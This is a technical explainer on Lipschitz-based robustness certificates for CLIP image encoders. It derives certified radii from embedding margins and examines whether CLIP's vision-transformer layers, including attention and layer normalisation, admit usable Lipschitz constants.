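# Lipschitz assumptions in robustness certificates and whether they hold for CLIP image encoders

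## What CLIP computes and what a robustness radius promises

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors in the same space, where the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the phrase "a photo of a dog". CLIP can therefore classify images using almost any list of categories a user writes. As with most image classifiers, someone can make it give a wrong answer by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see.

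A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the prediction on a given image. Some certificates for CLIP require the image encoder to be Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves more than L times as far as its input, for some fixed number L. OpenAI did not train CLIP to satisfy any particular L, so the certified size is only as reliable as the value of L used to calculate it.

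### From an image to a class

The image encoder, or backbone, is a vision transformer in most CLIP models. It cuts the image into square patches and passes information between them through attention layers. OpenAI also trained versions with a ResNet, an older design built mainly from convolutions. The text encoder is a transformer.

OpenAI trained the two encoders on batches drawn from 400 million captioned images, adjusting the weights so that each image scored high with its own caption and low with the other captions in the batch. This objective does not limit how fast an image's vector can change as its pixels change. An encoder is unconstrained if neither its architecture nor its training imposes such a limit.

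*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how to classify with it. The user writes one prompt per category, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and runs all the prompts through the text encoder. Write $\phi(x)$ for the image encoder's output on image $x$, and $\psi(t_k)$ for the text encoder's output on the prompt for class $k$. CLIP divides each vector by its own length:

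$$z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\psi(t_k)}{\|\psi(t_k)\|_2}.$$

These unit vectors are the embeddings. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the score $s_k(x) = \langle z(x), w_k \rangle$ lies between −1 and 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. This procedure is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled example images for the categories.

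The text embeddings do not depend on the image, so once the user has fixed the prompts, the image encoder $\phi$ alone determines the classifier. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) bases its formulas on this fact. Altering an image can therefore change the prediction only by changing the output of $\phi$.

To turn these scores into probabilities, CLIP multiplies every cosine by a number called the logit scale and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. The logit scale was learned in training, with a cap of 100, and is about 100 in the released models. OpenAI's code repository, *CLIP*, describes the model's outputs as cosine similarities times 100. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, writes the same scaling as division by a temperature of 0.01. The scaling cannot change which class ranks first, but it turns small differences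 in angle into much larger differences in probability.

The examples in CLIP's repository show how much the scale magnifies small differences in cosine. For one image and the three prompts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", CLIP gives probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. With a scale of 100, the ratio of two probabilities is $e^{100 \times \text{gap}}$, where the gap is the difference between the two cosines. So "a diagram" beat "a dog" by $\ln(0.9928/0.0042)/100$, or about 0.055. The second example uses an image from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. CLIP gives "snake" 65.3% and "turtle" 12.3%, a gap of about 0.017. This gap in cosine between the predicted class and its closest rival is called the embedding margin. Lipschitz certificates start from this margin, which can be only a few hundredths even when the predicted probability is 99.3%.

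### Measuring a change to an image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$, which an attacker chooses so that CLIP misclassifies $x + \delta$. "Small" means that some norm of $\delta$ stays within a budget $\varepsilon$, and $x + \delta$ must still be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

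The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.

If every pixel of a four-pixel grey image is brightened by 0.02, the l-infinity norm of the change is 0.02, because that is the most any pixel changes. The l2 norm is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.02^2} = 0.04$. Brightening only one pixel by 0.04 gives the same l2 norm but doubles the l-infinity norm to 0.04. In a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, two changes with the same l2 norm can have l-infinity norms that differ by far more than a factor of two.

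Work on CLIP mostly states its budgets in l-infinity, as multiples of 1/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so 1/255 is the smallest change they can record. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests plain CLIP against ten steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels to raise the classifier's error and pulls them back whenever they leave the budget. At a budget of 1/255, the attack cut accuracy from 59.69% to 1.15% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, and from 87.44% to 1.04% on a set of cat and dog breeds. Schlarmann and colleagues, who worked with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, describe the original CLIP as completely non-robust. Researchers have proposed many defences, but *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) still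 starts from the premise that ordinary CLIP is vulnerable to imperceptible l-infinity perturbations.

### Attacks that failed, and proofs

There are two different ways to show that a model withstands perturbations. The first is to attack it and count the images it still classifies correctly, which measures its empirical robustness. The defence that Liu and colleagues propose reaches 58.42% on ImageNet under the same kind of ten-step attack, up from 1.15%. However, a stronger attack might find harmful perturbations that this one missed.

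There is precedent for this worry. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands known attacks, but stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later weaken it.

The second way is to find a certified radius. For an image $x$, this is a number $r$ together with a proof that every image closer to $x$ than $r$, in a stated norm, gets the same prediction as $x$. The proof covers every perturbation smaller than $r$, including ones nobody has thought of.

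Attacks and certificates give upper and lower bounds on a model's robust accuracy, the fraction of test images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given budget. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound because the attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error. The fraction of images with a correct prediction and a certified radius at least as large as the budget is a lower bound because the certified radius may be much smaller than the distance to the real decision boundary. In the worst case, the lower bound is zero while the upper bound is fairly high, and the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere between them.

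Brau and colleagues add two cautions. A certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong about $x$ will stay wrong within the certified radius. Robustness and certifiability are also independent. A model may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance can be tiny if the margins are small. A radius that is correct but too small to cover any perturbation of practical interest is called a vacuous bound.

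Lipschitz constants are popular in robustness certification because they take little computation to use. Exact verification, which determines whether any harmful perturbation exists within a given size limit, is NP-complete even for plain feed-forward ReLU networks, so it becomes impractical as networks grow. Once a Lipschitz constant for the network is known, certifying an image takes a single run of the model, but establishing that constant is difficult.

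### What a Lipschitz constant is

For a function $f$ and a set $S$ of allowed inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of distinct points in the set:

$$L = \sup_{\substack{x, x' \in S \\ x \neq x'}} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_{\text{out}}}{\|x - x'\|_{\text{in}}}.$$

If the supremum is infinite, $f$ is not Lipschitz on $S$. If it is finite, it is the smallest bound a proof can use, because for any smaller number some pair of inputs violates the inequality that the proof needs. A larger bound is also valid but gives a smaller radius.

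The Lipschitz constant depends on the input norm, the output norm and the set $S$, so "the encoder has constant 5" has no definite meaning unless we specify all three.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the input norm. Let $f$ add up the four pixel values of the small image above. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 raises the sum by 0.08, which is twice the l2 norm of the change and four times its l-infinity norm. No other perturbation gives a higher ratio, so the constant is 2 for l2 and 4 for l-infinity. The constant also depends on the units of the input. Before an image enters CLIP, the standard preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation of roughly 0.26 to 0.28, which stretches distances by a factor of up to 3.8. A constant measured on preprocessed images can therefore be too small by that factor for a radius in raw pixel values.

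On the output side, the usual choice for CLIP is Euclidean distance between image vectors. These can be the raw outputs $\phi(x)$ or the embeddings $z(x)$, which CLIP computes by dividing each raw output by its length. Doubling every raw output doubles the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$ but leaves the embeddings and predictions unchanged. A theorem that assumes a Lipschitz constant must therefore specify whether it is for $\phi$ or $z$.

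The set of inputs can decide whether a constant exists at all. Consider $f(x) = x^2$ in one variable. For any two points $a$ and $b$,

$$|a^2 - b^2| = |a + b| \cdot |a - b|,$$

so the ratio of output distance to input distance is $|a+b|$. If both points lie between 0 and 1, the ratio never exceeds 2, and the constant on that interval is 2. Between −10 and 10 the constant is 20. On the whole line there is none: the points 1,000 and 1,001 already give a ratio of 2,001, and larger points give larger ratios without end.

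A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs in the domain. For $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, it is 2. A local constant holds only within a stated neighbourhood of one input. Within 0.1 of 0.5, both $a$ and $b$ are at most 0.6, so the local constant is 1.2. Local constants are attractive for certificates because they are never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

CLIP is also the name of a training method unrelated to OpenAI's model. *CLIP: Cheap Lipschitz Training of Neural Networks* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant to the training loss. The paper tests this method on a one-variable regression problem and on classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small grey images of digits and clothing. Its results are not evidence about the Lipschitz constant of OpenAI's model.

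### The theorem and the model on disk

These theorems have the same form: if the encoder is L-Lipschitz, the prediction cannot change within a radius r, which grows with the embedding margin and shrinks as L grows. The mathematics may be correct, but an ordinary CLIP model does not come with the value of L needed to compute r.

The defence of Liu and colleagues shows why the size of the Lipschitz constant matters. It leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and refines the image and text embeddings in a loop. One of its theorems assumes that the image step of the loop is Lipschitz in the input, with constant $L_x$, and concludes that the embedding on which the loop settles moves by at most about $L_x$ times the size of the perturbation. If $L_x$ were 1, a perturbation of size 0.01 could move the embedding by at most about 0.01. If $L_x$ were 1,000, the theorem would still hold, but it would allow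 a movement of about 10, which is no restriction because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

To turn a theorem of this kind into a radius for a particular model and image, four things have to hold.

1. The prediction has a positive margin, in the same scores that the theorem uses. This is the easy one, because anybody can read it off a single run of the model, provided they work with cosines where the theorem calls for cosines and do not slip in the versions multiplied by 100.
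2. A finite L exists for the set of inputs in question. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers has one, with the exception of networks that contain attention layers. Vision transformers contain attention layers.
3. Somebody knows a value that L does not exceed. Training leaves a network with whatever constant it happens to have, and computing that constant exactly is NP-hard, as Bungert and colleagues point out. Without a known and small L, in the view of Brau and colleagues, even a large margin is no evidence of robustness.
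4. The norm in which L holds is the norm in which the radius is stated. In the four-pixel image, an l2 radius of 0.03 does not cover the change that brightened every pixel by 0.02, because the l2 norm of that change is 0.04. Someone who misread the radius as an l-infinity radius would believe that it did.

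## How a Lipschitz encoder turns an embedding margin into a radius

A Lipschitz certificate for CLIP takes only a few lines to derive because each score is linear in the image embedding, being its dot product with a fixed text vector. The derivation below assumes that the embedding $z$ is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm with a known constant L, so a perturbation $\delta$ moves the embedding by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$.

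### The derivation

Let $y$ be the predicted class for image $x$ and $j$ any other class. The gap between their scores is

$$g_j(x) = s_y(x) - s_j(x) = \langle z(x),\, w_y - w_j \rangle,$$

and the smallest of these gaps is the embedding margin. Adding $\delta$ to the image changes the gap to

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \langle z(x+\delta) - z(x),\, w_y - w_j \rangle.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of a dot product to the product of the two lengths. Applying it to the last term, and then applying the Lipschitz assumption, gives

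$$g_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x) - \|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_2\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2 \;\ge\; g_j(x) - L\,\|\delta\|_2\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2.$$

Class $j$ cannot catch up with $y$ while the right-hand side is positive. To rule out every rival at once, take the smallest perturbation size at which any of them could catch up:

$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{g_j(x)}{L\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. The predicted class leads its closest rival by 0.06, about the lead that "a diagram" had over "a dog", and the cosine between the two text vectors is 0.75. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so the text vectors are 0.707 apart. The radius is therefore $0.06/(0.707L)$, which is 0.085 if $L = 1$ and 0.0042 if $L = 20$.

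These are l2 lengths in raw pixel values. Changing $n$ values by one level (1/255) each produces a perturbation of length $\sqrt{n}/255$. The radius of 0.085 therefore covers one-level changes to any 468 of an image's 150,528 values. The radius of 0.0042 covers a one-level change to only one value.

The class that determines the radius need not be the runner-up. Suppose the example had a third class that scored 0.07 below the predicted class and whose text vector had a cosine of 0.5 with $w_y$. The two text vectors would be at distance 1, so with L = 1 the third class could match the predicted class's score at a radius of 0.07, before the runner-up could at 0.085. The more two text vectors differ, the faster moving the embedding can close the gap between their scores. A certificate therefore depends on the list of prompts, and adding a class can shrink the radius but never enlarge it.

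The argument dates from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017), which proved it for any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable. The proof bounds how far the difference between two scores can fall along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, using the largest gradient of that difference within a distance R of $x$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derived the same radius directly from a Lipschitz assumption and extended it to ReLU networks, which have points where no gradient exists.

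Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave the version that fits CLIP. For a network that ends in a fully connected layer, they multiplied the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer by the distance between two rows of that layer's weight matrix. In CLIP, text embeddings take the place of those rows, and they come from prompts a user writes instead of being learned from labelled images.

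Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem also covers local Lipschitz constants. If L holds only within a distance R of the image, the certified radius is the smaller of R and the value from the formula, because the embedding might change much faster beyond R. In the running example, an L of 1 proved only within 0.05 of the image gives a certified radius of 0.05 rather than 0.085.

### Moving the embedding and moving the pixels

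The first inequality in the derivation shows that the prediction does not change if the embedding moves by less than $g_j/\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ for every rival $j$. It follows from geometry alone, so it holds for every encoder, even one that is easy to attack. The second inequality bounds how far the embedding can move for a given change in pixels, and it is the only step that uses the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

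The geometric step is also nearly exact. In embedding space, the points where classes $y$ and $j$ tie form a plane, and $g_j/\|w_y-w_j\|_2$ is the distance from $z(x)$ to that plane. Hein and Andriushchenko similarly note that their bound equals the true distance to the boundary for linear classifiers. CLIP embeddings have length 1, but the nearest point on the plane does not, so no image can have it as its embedding. In the running example, the nearest point on the plane that does have length 1 is 0.08493 away, compared with 0.08485 for the plane itself. Almost all the slack in a CLIP certificate therefore comes from the pixel step.

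Liu and colleagues prove the two steps separately. One of their lemmas states that a margin of $\gamma$ tolerates any embedding movement up to $\gamma/2$, so the margin of 0.06 allows a movement of 0.03. This lemma makes no assumption about the encoder. A separate theorem bounds how far a perturbed image can move the embedding, and it assumes the constant $L_x$ discussed in the previous section.

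Without a value for that constant, the lemma does not rule out complete fragility. It also holds for ordinary CLIP, where an attack succeeds when a tiny change in pixels moves the embedding further than the margin allows.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove another geometric result. They fine-tune CLIP's image encoder to resist attacks and want to preserve its ordinary accuracy, so they bound how much the cosine scores can change when fine-tuning moves an image's raw output by a given distance. The theorem compares the original and fine-tuned encoders on the same unperturbed image, so it isn't evidence that small pixel changes cause small changes in an encoder's output.

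The pixel step is conservative even when L is exact. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues explain why in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies models that label every pixel of an image. A Lipschitz bound replaces the set of outputs that perturbed images can produce with a full ball around the original output, and many points in that ball may correspond to no permitted perturbation. For CLIP, the formula allows for an embedding that moves at the maximum rate directly toward the nearest competing class, whether or not any perturbation achieves both. Massena and colleagues accept this loss of precision because it lets them certify with very little computation.

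The inequality also means that a single successful attack can refute a claimed value of L. Suppose a perturbation of l2 length 0.01 makes the closest rival win in the running example. The embedding must then have moved at least 0.085, so L must be at least 8.5.

### The variants margin/(2L) and margin/(√2 L)

Many certificates drop the distance between text vectors and divide the margin by $2L$ or $\sqrt{2}L$. L usually means something different in each formula.

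The formula margin/(2L) bounds each score separately. Every text vector has length 1, so if the embedding has Lipschitz constant L, no score can change by more than $L\|\delta\|_2$. In the worst case, the top score falls by that amount while another rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by $2L\|\delta\|_2$. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) build this reasoning into a classifier in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The classifier uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each class score and abstains unless the top score would remain highest after such a worst-case change. They describe the worst-case assumption as conservative, and their appendix gives a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores.

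For CLIP, the worst case needs two text vectors that point in opposite directions, since only then is the distance between them 2. If their cosine is 0.75, the distance is 0.707 and the two scores tend to rise and fall together, so no movement of the embedding can lower one score and raise the other, both at their maximum rates. Using 2 instead of 0.707 makes the radius 2.8 times too small, though it remains valid.

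The formula with $\sqrt{2}$ requires a Lipschitz constant $L_F$ for the whole vector of scores, $F(x) = (s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x))$. In the proof by Tsuzuku and colleagues, if the scores of the winner and a rival change by $a_1$ and $a_2$, then $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ is at most $(L_F\|\delta\|_2)^2$. The gap shrinks by at most $|a_1|+|a_2|$, and this sum is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L_F\|\delta\|_2$, which it reaches when the two changes have equal size. The factor is smaller than 2 because $L_F$ limits the two changes jointly, so they can't both be as large as $L_F\|\delta\|_2$.

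The second formula is not necessarily better for CLIP. If W is the matrix whose rows are the text vectors, then $F(x) = W z(x)$. If we know only that the embedding has Lipschitz constant L, the best general bound on $L_F$ is L times the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. That factor is large when all the text vectors point in similar directions. Moving the embedding in their shared direction raises every score, which changes F a lot but hardly affects which class scores highest. The bound on $L_F$ still includes this change, which makes the certified radius smaller.

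When every pair of classes has cosine similarity 0.75, the spectral norm is 1.32 for two classes and 8.7 for 100. The table gives the radii for the running example, assuming every other class scores at least 0.06 below the top class.

| Formula | What the constant bounds | Radius if the embedding's L is 1 | Radius if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap / (L × text distance), smallest over rivals | the embedding | 0.085 | 0.0042 |
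| margin / (2L) | each score separately | 0.030 | 0.0015 |
| margin / (√2 L_F), two classes | the whole score vector | 0.032 | 0.0016 |
| margin / (√2 L_F), 100 classes | the whole score vector | 0.0049 | 0.00024 |

Margin/(2L) is slightly looser than the $\sqrt{2}$ formula with two classes but much tighter with 100. Both can be improved on when the text vectors are available, as they always are for CLIP. A direct bound on $L_F$ could be smaller than the one in the table if the encoder rarely moves its output in the text vectors' shared direction, but someone would have to prove this for the particular encoder.

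Putting the embedding's L straight into the $\sqrt{2}$ formula gives a radius of 0.042 in the example. That radius is valid because the text vectors there have a non-negative cosine, and unit vectors with a non-negative cosine are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues' proof does not cover this use of the formula. When the text vectors have a negative cosine, the formula can overstate the radius.

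The divisor also depends on the norm. Brau and colleagues state the score-vector theorem for a general l_p norm, with a divisor of $2^{1/q}L$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For l2 this is $\sqrt{2}L$. For l-infinity it is 2L, because every score can then change by the maximum amount at the same time. When a paper gives the radius as margin/(2L), the formula alone therefore does not show whether it is an l2 radius from constants for single scores or an l-infinity radius from a constant for the whole score vector.

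### Two mismatches between the margin and the constant

A certificate is valid only if the margin and the Lipschitz constant L are defined for the same quantity. For CLIP, that quantity could be the raw outputs, embeddings, cosines, scaled cosines or probabilities.

The most damaging mismatch involves the logit scale. CLIP's code returns cosines multiplied by 100, so the gap in the running example appears as 6 instead of 0.06. Dividing 6 by a constant for the unscaled embedding gives

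$$\frac{6}{1 \times 0.707} = 8.5,$$

a hundred times the correct radius. Multiplying the scores by 100 also multiplies the rate at which they change by 100. The correct constant for the scaled gap is $100 \times L \times 0.707$, and the two factors of 100 cancel. Rescaling a classifier's outputs cannot make it more robust.

A radius of 8.5 should look suspicious in any case. Changing all 150,528 input values by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 6.1, so the mistaken certificate would cover every attack that changes each value by at most 4/255. Yet attacks limited to 1/255 per value are enough to defeat ordinary CLIP on most images.

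Probabilities are a safer starting point, but they give a smaller radius than necessary. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that the softmax has an l2 constant of exactly 1/2, where earlier papers had reported 1. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so in the two-class example with L = 1, the probability vector has a constant of at most $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 1.32$, or 66. The gap in probability is 0.995, and the $\sqrt{2}$ formula gives a radius of 0.011. This radius is valid but only about an eighth of 0.085, because the softmax flattens out when one class has nearly all the probability, while the bound uses its steepest slope throughout. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the scores before the softmax.

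The other mismatch arises because CLIP divides its raw output $\phi(x)$ by the length $\|\phi(x)\|_2$ to get the embedding $z(x)$. Methods for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant often give a constant $L_\phi$ for the raw output. Computing a radius from $L_\phi$ and a gap between cosines leaves out this length.

There is a simple way to put it back. Dividing all the scores by the same positive length does not change which is largest, so the derivation works just as well on raw outputs. The raw gap is the cosine gap times $\|\phi(x)\|_2$, and the radius becomes

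$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{\|\phi(x)\|_2 \; g_j(x)}{L_\phi\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2}.$$

In the running example with $L_\phi = 20$, leaving the length out of the formula gives a radius of 0.0042. If the raw output has length 10, the correct radius is 0.042, so the mistaken one is still valid but ten times too small. If the raw output has length 0.5, the correct radius is 0.0021, and the mistaken one is twice what has been proved. The opposite mistake, using a raw gap with a constant for the normalised embedding, overstates the radius whenever the raw output is longer than 1.

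The proof of Schlarmann and colleagues' theorem uses only two vectors, so the theorem also applies to one encoder's outputs on a clean and a perturbed image. If these outputs are a distance $t$ apart before normalisation, they are at most $2t/\|\phi(x)\|_2$ apart afterwards. This bound gives another valid radius, half as large as the one above.

The dependence on length matters for any encoder whose designers control $L_\phi$. Even if the raw output has Lipschitz constant 1, the constant of the embedding $z$ can be many times larger, because a small change to a very short raw output can reverse its direction. Such an encoder still yields a certificate if the calculation uses the raw gap, or equivalently multiplies the cosine gap by the length of the raw output on that image.

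## Why a standard CLIP encoder comes with no usable global constant

Every formula for the radius needs a value for L. The obvious way to look for one is to work out how much each step of the encoder can stretch a distance. The table does this for CLIP's vision transformer. The order of the steps comes from IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clip_model*, a copy of OpenAI's code in a library for rating image quality. Distances are l2, and "all inputs" includes vectors that no image could produce.

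| Step | Lipschitz on all inputs? | l2 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel standardisation | Yes | 3.83 |
| Patch embedding | Yes | Spectral norm of its weight matrix |
| Adding the class token and position vectors | Yes | 1 |
| Layer normalisation | Yes | At most 316 times its largest gain |
| Self-attention | No | None on all inputs, finite if token lengths have a limit |
| Feed-forward part | Yes | At most 1.1 times the product of two spectral norms |
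| Residual connection | Yes, if the part it bypasses is | At most 1 plus the constant of that part |
| Final projection | Yes | Spectral norm of its weight matrix |
| Scaling to length 1 | No | 1 divided by the length of the vector |

Layer normalisation, self-attention and the scaling to length 1 prevent a standard CLIP encoder from having a usable global Lipschitz constant. The other steps have constants, or bounds on them, that can be calculated from the weights.

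### The steps with simple constants

Standardisation divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation. This stretches changes in green the most, by a factor of 3.83, and changes in blue the least, by 3.63. In the running example, a constant of 20 measured on standardised inputs could be as high as 76.5 for raw pixels, which would reduce the radius from 0.0042 to 0.0011.

The next step is patch embedding. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, splits a 224 by 224 image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. It multiplies the 3,072 values in each square by the same matrix to get a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The l2 constant of this step is the spectral norm of the matrix. Using the matrix 49 times does not raise the constant, because the squares don't overlap, so each pixel affects only one token. The encoder then appends a 50th token, called the class token, and adds a position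 vector to every token. The class token and position vectors are the same for every image, so they cancel when we subtract one image's tokens from another's.

The tokens now pass through 12 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part multiplies each token separately by a matrix, applies the activation function QuickGELU, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.702x)$, to every coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of a similar function, Swish, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, at about 1.1. QuickGELU has the same constant because it is Swish with its input multiplied by 1.702 and its output divided by 1.702.

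A residual connection adds a part's input to its output. If the part has Lipschitz constant L, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + L, as Luo and colleagues show. This bound can't fall below 1, even when L is close to 0. ViT-B/32 has 24 of these connections, and their bounds multiply.

After the last block, the encoder keeps only the class token, normalises it and multiplies it by a projection matrix to give the raw output $\phi(x)$.

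### Dividing by a quantity that can be small

Layer normalisation rescales each token by the spread of its own coordinates:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's coordinates, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and bias for each coordinate. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. CLIP's code does not set it, so it takes PyTorch's default of 0.00001.

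Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, work out the Jacobian of this function, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. Leaving the gain aside, the Jacobian deletes any change that shifts all coordinates equally and multiplies any other change by at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. The l2 slope is therefore at most

$$\frac{\max_d |\gamma_d|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} \;\le\; \frac{\max_d |\gamma_d|}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

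With a gain of 1, the slope of layer normalisation is about 1 at a token whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The slope is 95 when the standard deviation is 0.01, and it approaches 316 as the coordinates become equal. If $\epsilon$ were 0, there would be no finite Lipschitz constant. The worst-case slope of every layer normalisation in CLIP therefore depends on $\epsilon$, which is included to prevent division by zero.

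The choice of norm also matters. Kim and colleagues prove an l-infinity bound, which they describe as loose. With 768 coordinates, it is about 243,000 times the largest gain.

A slope of 316 may not occur for any real image, because it requires a token whose coordinates are all nearly equal, and the trained weights may never produce one. This would be easy to check for the first layer normalisation. Its input token is a linear function of the patch plus a fixed vector, so finding the valid patch whose token has the smallest variance is a convex quadratic problem that standard solvers can handle. But the inputs to ViT-B/32's other 25 layer normalisations have already passed through nonlinear steps, and ruling out nearly constant tokens there is about as hard as certifying the network itself.

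The final scaling to length 1 divides the raw output by its length, without adding an $\epsilon$. If the output has length $\ell$, a small movement at right angles to it changes its direction by $1/\ell$ times the size of the movement. This factor is 0.1 at length 10 and 100 at length 0.01, and it grows without limit as the length approaches zero. CLIP's architecture does not rule out a valid image with a raw output of zero, whose embedding would be undefined. If no such image exists, the lengths have a positive minimum, because $\phi$ is continuous and the set of valid images is closed and bounded. The embedding $z$ would then have a finite constant on valid images, but using it would require proving a value for that minimum. A certificate can avoid the problem by working with the raw output and its constant $L_\phi$, as in the formula at the end of the previous section.

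### Attention with no limit on its inputs

Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one attention head computes

$$f_i = V\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i^\top A x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i^\top A x_k}},$$

where A and V are matrices built from the learned weights. A comes from two smaller matrices: one turns token $i$ into a query, the other turns token $j$ into a key, and the dot product of the two determines how much weight $j$ gets. Each layer of ViT-B/32 has 12 heads running side by side.

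Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs. This holds for every l_p norm from p = 1 to infinity and any number of heads, provided the weight matrices are nonzero.

They prove it first for tokens that are single numbers, and a small case shows the whole mechanism. Let A and V both be 1, and let the three tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$. The first token's dot product with every token is zero, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is their average, 0. Now move the first token to $h$ and leave the others where they are. Its output becomes

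$$f_1(h) = \frac{h\,e^{h^2} + t\,e^{ht} - t\,e^{-ht}}{e^{h^2} + e^{ht} + e^{-ht}}.$$

When $h$ is small, the numerator is close to $h + 2t^2h$ and the denominator is close to 3. The derivative at $h = 0$ is therefore

$$f_1'(0) = \frac{2t^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

The slope is 1 at $t = 1$ and 67 at $t = 10$. At $t = 10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its attention weights from a third each to 66% on the token at 10, 25% on itself and 9% on the token at −10. The output rises from 0 to 5.8. The slope grows without bound as $t$ increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every $t$.

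For N tokens, the derivative at a zero token is the attention weight A times the variance of the tokens, plus 1/N. The variance appears because a token at zero attends equally to all the tokens. When it moves slightly, the spread of the other tokens affects both how fast its attention shifts and how far its output moves as a result.

CLIP's attention layers add learned biases to the queries and keys, so a token at zero need not have a query of zero. But Kim and colleagues show that if the query matrix has full rank, some other token cancels the query bias, and the slope at that token can be as large as it would be without the biases. They also used gradient ascent to search for inputs that increase the Jacobian norm of a trained attention layer, and the norm kept increasing, as the theorem predicts.

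### What layer normalisation changes

Kim and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is unsuitable where an application requires a Lipschitz network. Their proof relies on tokens of unlimited size, which CLIP's attention layers never receive, so the theorem does not rule out that CLIP's vision transformer is Lipschitz.

Every block applies layer normalisation immediately before attention. Dividing by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$ limits the length of a token with D coordinates to at most $\sqrt{D}$, which is 27.7 for D = 768. The gain and bias then change this limit by an amount that depends only on their learned values. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) also observe in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that normalisation in transformers in general keeps the inputs of attention inside a ball whose radius R is set by the normalisation layer's parameters.

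With a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, $t$ in the worked case could be at most 27.7, and the slope at most 512.

That is enough to give the raw output $\phi$ of CLIP's vision transformer a finite global constant, even over images with impossible pixel values. Layer normalisation is Lipschitz on all inputs, and attention is Lipschitz on the ball that contains all of layer normalisation's possible outputs, so applying layer normalisation and then attention is Lipschitz on all inputs. The patch embedding, feed-forward parts, residual connections and final projection are Lipschitz too. Brau and colleagues' exception for networks with attention does not apply to this arrangement of layers.

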